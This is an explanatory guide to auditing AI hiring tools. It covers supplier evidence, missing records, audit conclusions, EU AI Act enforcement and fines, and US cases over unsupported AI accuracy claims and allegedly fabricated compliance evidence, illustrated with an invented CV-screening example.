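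The supplier doesn't control every change either. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. When another company retires a model, the GSA clause gives the contractor five business days to pass on the notice. Had the CV tool run on that model, the hospital could have heard as late as 7 October. If it wanted 30 days to test the replacement, the supplier would have had only 24 days from then to adapt the tool and run its own tests. The hospital should therefore ask to see the original notice and ask when the supplier plans to have a working replacement.

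The contract should also state what evidence is due when it ends. The GSA clause requires a written record that the contractor has deleted government data, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes and caches, unless the government directs otherwise. A similar record would show the hospital whether its applicants' data remain in a model that the supplier still sells.

### When the supplier says the evidence is confidential

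A supplier can reasonably refuse to share some records. Another employer's review log names its recruiters and applicants, so the supplier should not show it to the hospital. Source code, model weights and details of an unfixed fault also need protection. But a test date, a release number or the count of women in a test reveals very little. Most of the records in the evidence request are like this, so a supplier that calls all of them trade secrets should have to explain why.

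Schnurr warns that if suppliers of models and components see their duties to share information as uncertain or excessive, they may stop offering their products for high-risk uses. The concern is plausible, though some of the companies that gave the research support or input have a stake in how those duties are set. A model developer earning a few hundred euros a month from the CV company won't want to answer a long questionnaire from each of its customers. This is a good reason to ask for fewer records and choose them carefully.

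For sensitive records, the hospital can propose supervised viewing, in which its expert reads them on the supplier's screen and takes notes but keeps no copies. The expert should choose the records during the visit, because a selection prepared by the supplier will probably contain the most favorable ones. The expert should also ask the supplier to search the archive for every test of the release, including failures. The notes should include versions, hashes and counts, because the hospital won't be able to look at the files again.

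An independent report is more practical when several customers want the same answer. The supplier gives one expert access under a confidentiality agreement, and each customer receives the conclusions. A hospital using such a report should check who chose and paid the expert, which release the report covers, and whether the hospital would have legal recourse if the conclusions turn out to be wrong. Small buyers can share the cost. In a hypothetical case, ten clinics could each contribute €3,000 to a €30,000 examination that none could afford alone.

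In an escrow arrangement, the supplier deposits its code and documents with a third party, which releases them if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. This protects the hospital against losing access, but a sealed deposit isn't evidence about oversight or bias, and it may be incomplete. The third party can check it by building the software from the deposited files and comparing the result with the product on sale. If the supplier also deposits its test archive after each new version, rewriting old results during a dispute becomes harder. The deposit can't include a language model that the supplier can only access over the internet.

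A buyer with little bargaining power may do best by making part of the payment depend on an acceptance test that the buyer runs. The supplier can keep its code and training data private, and a hospital buying a hiring tool, for example, still learns how many suitable nurses the tool would reject.

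## What happens when a link is missing

A supplier that refuses to show a record may be protecting a secret, or it may not have the record. If the hospital asks for proof that the fictional CV tool holds back unreviewed rejections, and the answer doesn't settle the matter, the right next step depends on what is missing. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Gap | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
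| The claim is too vague to test | Two auditors read the same log and reach opposite verdicts | Rewrite the claim before anyone reads the log again |
| The function does not exist | Engineers can't find any code that holds a rejection | Build the function or drop the claim |
| The function exists but is off | The settings history shows the hold off from 3 to 9 October | Switch it on, restrict who can change it, and check that week's rejections |
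| Nobody kept a record | The log has no field for the reviewer | Add the field, and make the claim only for later rejections |
| The record concerns another version | The test report is for release 3.4, and the customer runs 3.6 | Repeat the test on 3.6 |
| The record is gone | Log entries stop on 6 October and resume on 8 October | Search backups and other systems; report the loss |
| The record contradicts the claim | A complete log has no review before a rejection email | Fix the fault, review the affected applications and correct the claim |

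The same sign can have several causes. An empty week in the review log could mean that the hold was off and nobody reviewed anything, or that recruiters worked as usual while the log failed. The settings history and the mail log will often show which happened, so both are worth reading before choosing a remedy.

### Missing evidence and evidence of failure

An unreviewed rejection breaks the promise, but if the log is lost, an auditor can't tell whether the promise was kept. An auditor who treats a lost log as proof of failure may wrongly accuse recruiters who reviewed every application. If the auditor instead treats an unreviewed rejection as a documentation problem, the company improves its paperwork and the applicant never gets a review.

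This distinction seems to reward companies for losing records. A company whose log would have shown 40 unreviewed rejections is better off if the disk storing it fails. That is one reason to treat the lost log as a separate finding with its own consequences.

The AI Act also puts the burden of proof on the provider. Under Article 16 in Osborne Clarke's text, if an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must demonstrate that its system conforms. A provider with no evidence fails this duty even if the system works perfectly. Article 83 treats unavailable technical documentation as non-compliance in itself, and the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn if the provider doesn't produce the documentation. An auditor could therefore be right to call the claim about the hold undecidable, and an authority could still be right to find a breach.

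### Nonconformities and qualified conclusions

Certifiers grade their findings by severity. LRQA classes a nonconformity as major if part of the management system is missing or unimplemented, or if evidence raises significant doubt about whether the company can meet its policy, legal duties or public commitments. Releasing three versions of the CV tool without the oversight test that the company's procedure requires would probably be major. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that hasn't yet had a significant effect. An undated training certificate would probably fall into this category.

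In a first audit, a major nonconformity delays approval until the auditors return to review the corrections. For a minor one, the company only has to propose a correction, which the certifier's office reviews before issuing the certificate. After certification, the auditors normally check minor nonconformities at the next visit. A major one leads to a special visit, normally within three months, which is the first phase of suspending and withdrawing the certificate.

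A buyer may not hear about any of this, because LRQA keeps its findings confidential unless the supplier agrees to share them or the accreditation body requires it. The buyer should therefore ask the supplier for its latest audit report and a list of open nonconformities, as well as the certificate.

When a link is missing, assurance practitioners modify their conclusion. Under ISAE 3000, the wording depends on whether they found an error or lacked evidence, and on how far the problem extends.

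| | Material, but limited in extent | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The evidence is insufficient | Qualified conclusion | No conclusion (a disclaimer), or withdrawal where the law allows |

Suppose the fictional company states that recruiters reviewed all of one employer's rejections in 2027. If it has lost one week of logs, the practitioner might accept the statement "except for the possible effects" of the missing logs. If the hold was off for a week and 200 rejections went out unreviewed, the practitioner might accept it "except for" those 200. Both conclusions are qualified, so a reader has to check the paragraph that explains why. If the whole year's logs are gone, the practitioner can't give a conclusion.

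### Refused certificates and required corrections

The CV tool follows the internal route, so it needs no certificate from a notified body. When a system needs a certificate but fails to meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse it and give detailed reasons. If the training data were at fault, the refusal must explain what was wrong with them, and the provider must retrain the system, not just rewrite the quality report, before applying again.

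A retrained model needs new accuracy and bias tests. If the fault is in a bought-in language model, the provider may have to replace it.

Certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years, and those for AI in Annex I products up to five. If a certified system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body sets a deadline for the provider to correct the fault. If the provider doesn't correct it in time, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, in proportion to the problem. The provider can appeal. Notified bodies must also inform one another of refusals, suspensions and withdrawals, which makes it harder to take a rejected file to a less careful assessor.

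Once a provider has reason to think that a system on the market doesn't conform, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

A market surveillance authority that suspects such a risk must evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, it orders a correction, withdrawal or recall, with a deadline of 15 working days at most. In that time a provider could switch the CV tool's hold back on, but could hardly collect new training data, retrain the model and repeat the tests. A provider with a serious data problem might have to take the tool off the market while it works on a solution.

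If the provider misses the deadline, the authority must ban or restrict the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The measure counts as justified if neither another member state's authority nor the Commission objects within three months. Under Article 82, an authority can also require changes to a system that meets every requirement of the Act but still presents a risk, so a provider with a complete evidence chain may still have to change its system.

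### Fines

| Infringement | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|
| Breach of a provider's or deployer's duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher |

For small and medium-sized companies, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the lower of the two figures applies. If the fictional provider is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fines are €600,000 and €200,000. A group with a turnover of €2 billion would face up to €60 million and €20 million. The actual fine also depends on the harm, whether the company acted intentionally, how well it cooperated and whether it reported the problem itself.

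For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also order a company to preserve data and documents, and impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies with an order. It can accept binding commitments in place of a finding, and reopen the case if the company gave it misleading information.

No authority can yet fine a hiring-tool provider for breaching the high-risk requirements, because those requirements don't apply until December 2027. The fine for misleading information covers replies to requests from authorities and notified bodies, so an exaggerated promise on a website falls mainly under advertising and consumer law.

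### What a buyer can do

A buyer's options depend mostly on its contract. Suppose the hospital has bought the CV tool and then learns that nobody tested the hold in the release it is running. It could respond in four ways:

- **Set a condition.** The hospital continues using the release if the supplier delivers a test result within 14 days.
- **Limit the use.** The tool still sorts applications, but recruiters send every rejection themselves.
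- **Withhold payment.** The contract might tie a fifth of the annual fee to a complete test record for each release.
- **Leave.** The hospital ends the contract if a second release arrives without a test.

Limiting use of the tool is probably the best first step. It protects applicants immediately, and the hospital doesn't have to prove that the supplier broke the contract. Withholding payment is riskier, because the hospital may itself be in breach if the contract doesn't allow it, and a small supplier that runs short of cash may cut back on testing. The hospital can credibly threaten to leave only if it can still hire nurses without the tool, so it should keep its old hiring procedure in working order. It should also secure its logs before it loses access to the supplier's servers.

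If a test record is missing, the hospital should usually set a deadline for supplying it. But if the hospital finds that the tool has already sent rejections nobody reviewed, it should stop that function immediately and discuss the contract later.

### Evidence that can be rebuilt

Some missing evidence can be produced later, provided that somebody kept the right materials.

| Missing evidence | Can the company rebuild it? |
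|---|---|
| Test of the hold in release 3.4.1 | Yes, if it archived the release and can still run it |
| Bias test of release 3.4.1 | Yes, if it also kept the applications and lawful data on group membership |
| Row count and hash of a training dataset | Yes, if it kept the exact file |
| The employer's settings on 12 October | Only from a change history or a backup |
| Proof that the pass mark came before the result | Only from a dated copy, such as an old entry in version control |
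| Who reviewed a rejection last March | No; sign-in records can show who was working, but not who decided |

A rerun shows how the old release behaves, so it can support the claim "the hold works in 3.4.1". It can't support "we test every release before sale", because it doesn't show that anyone tested the old version before release. A rerun may also be impossible if the tool depends on a language model that its supplier has since retired.

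The law's retention periods make this imbalance worse. Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation, including test reports, for ten years after the system goes on the market, while the minimum for logs is six months. In 2034, an authority may be able to read how the company tested the hold in 2028, but the log of who used it may be long gone. Article 18 doesn't list the software itself, so a provider that wants to rerun its tests later must choose to archive each release.

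Backdating evidence that can't be rebuilt can cast doubt on genuine records too. Suppose nobody recorded the reviews on one day in March, and in April a manager asks the recruiters to add the entries with the March date. Some of the new entries may be true, but an auditor can't distinguish them from the invented ones. If a sign-in record shows that one "reviewer" was on holiday that day, the auditor has reason to doubt everything else those recruiters wrote, and may be unable to verify a whole year of reviews instead of a single day.

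A company caught hiding a breach of its duties as a provider risks two fines, one for the breach and one for misleading the authority. The maximum fine for misleading the authority is the lower of the two, but the authority counts intent against the company when it sets the amount. A backdated file can also stop sales, because an importer that has sufficient reason to think a system's documentation is falsified must not put the system on the market.

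An honest late record gives the date it was written, names its source, and states what is missing: "Written on 12 April from the recruiter's memory and her sign-in record. No entry from March exists." This is weak evidence, but it doesn't make the rest of the log less credible.

### One finding from discovery to closure

In the earlier comparison of the CV tool's logs, 15 of 6,120 rejection emails had no matching review. Suppose this happened in March 2028, the employer was running release 4.1, and the Act's high-risk requirements applied to the tool. All the details are invented.

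| Date in 2028 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 April | The auditor matched the logs and reported the 15 emails |
| 4 April | The employer switched off the bulk action and stopped the routine deletion of logs |
| 6 April | The auditor and the provider established what had happened to each email |
| 7 April | The provider warned every customer using release 4.1 |
| 12 April | Recruiters reviewed the affected applications |
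| 18 April | Release 4.1.1 blocked an unreviewed rejection on all three routes |
| 2 June | The auditor matched the logs for May and found no email without a review |
| 5 June | The auditor closed the finding |

Three of the 15 emails were second copies of rejections that recruiters had reviewed. Ten went out through the bulk action on the night of 14 March, the day after the employer installed release 4.1. The review log for that night was complete, so these ten contradicted the claim for March. The other two went out during an hour when log entries were missing because a disk had filled up. The auditor could not determine whether these two contradicted the claim, and reported the missing hour separately.

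Recruiters then reviewed all 12 applications and concluded that three applicants should have advanced. The employer invited two of them to an interview. It had already filled the job the third had applied for, so it could only apologise and explain. The new entries had April dates and referred to the March rejections.

The immediate cause was a developer's rewrite of the mail module, which left the bulk action outside the hold. The release software should have blocked version 4.1, but it accepted any passing result for the oversight test and found an old one for version 4.0. The provider therefore changed the release software to require a result for the exact version. If it had repaired only the hold, the next rewrite could have brought the fault back.

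A certifier could argue for either a minor or a major nonconformity. The fault looks minor because it affected one employer on one night, and the ten unreviewed rejections are about 0.16% of the month's total. The stronger reason for grading it major is that the release check had been accepting old results, so nobody could be sure that the other functions in version 4.1 worked either. The company had also publicly promised that recruiters review every rejection.

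The auditor waited for a full month of use before closing the finding, because the test on 18 April showed only that the hold worked when a tester tried it. Closing the finding did not change the verdict for March. The company could make a new claim about May, but it could not say that recruiters had reviewed every rejection that spring.

### Enforcement against unsupported claims

American authorities have used ordinary law on deceptive marketing to act against AI companies over claims like these. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for its claims of "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It also alleged that the company lacked adequate support for its claim that a photo or video couldn't fool the system.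 IntelliVision had said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, it used images of about 100,000 people. The article also reports that test results from NIST undermined the company's performance claims.

The other two cases each concern a single accuracy figure. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text, and Pieces Technologies sold software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff.

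| Company | Claim | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | No gender or racial bias; training on millions of faces | No adequate support for the bias claim; images of about 100,000 people | FTC order, final in January 2025 |
| Workado | 98% accuracy | 53% on general text in independent tests, according to the FTC | FTC order, final in August 2025 |
| Pieces Technologies | Fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | The Texas attorney general considered the figures probably inaccurate | Settlement in September 2024; the company denied wrongdoing |

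The three companies' records had different faults. IntelliVision had no test that could support its claim about bias, and counting the people in its training data would have contradicted its claim about faces. Workado's model had learned to classify academic writing, according to the FTC, but the company sold it for all kinds of text. A good result on academic papers would therefore have been little evidence that it worked on blog posts. Pieces' figure depended heavily on what counted as a "severe" hallucination, and the settlement requires the company to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure.

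All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlements mostly govern what the companies may say in future. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) reports that IntelliVision can't claim its software is free of bias without "competent and reliable testing". Workado must have and keep evidence for its accuracy claims. None of the three paid a fine, although a later breach of an FTC order can lead to penalties.

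### False and pre-filled evidence

An individual can also face criminal charges. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced the indictment of a former senior manager at a company that supplied cloud services to federal agencies. According to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor* (2026), prosecutors accuse her of falsely claiming that the company had required security controls in place, and of obstructing an audit by concealing deficiencies. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud* reports that the platform allegedly lacked the required access controls, logging and monitoring, and that colleagues had repeatedly warned about this. The case doesn't concern AI, and an indictment is only an accusation. But a manager who told customers that the CV tool logs every review, knowing that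 it didn't, would be making the kind of false claim alleged here.

In March 2026 an anonymous accuser alleged that Delve, an American start-up that automates compliance work, had fabricated evidence for SOC 2 reports and for ISO 27001, the information security standard. The accuser also alleged that Delve had sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights reports allegations that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical and that drafts contained test procedures and conclusions before customers had submitted any evidence.

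Delve denies the allegations, which remain unproven. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors are responsible for the reports and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported in April that Delve's founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign". By then, the start-up programme Y Combinator had removed the company.

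Identical wording alone would be weak evidence of fabrication. Two honest reports on similar companies can share most of their text, and a template that lists common risks may help a small provider remember them. A prompt such as "Describe how you tested the hold" is also useful. The problem begins when the template supplies the answer, such as "We tested the hold and found no exceptions", which is a false record if nobody has run the test.

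A buyer can look for details that could only have come from this product, such as a release number, a failed attempt or the name of an unusual setting, and check that the conclusion is dated after the evidence. It can also ask the audit firm what it tested. These checks matter because, as IANS Research warns, the liability may fall on the companies that relied on a flawed certificate.
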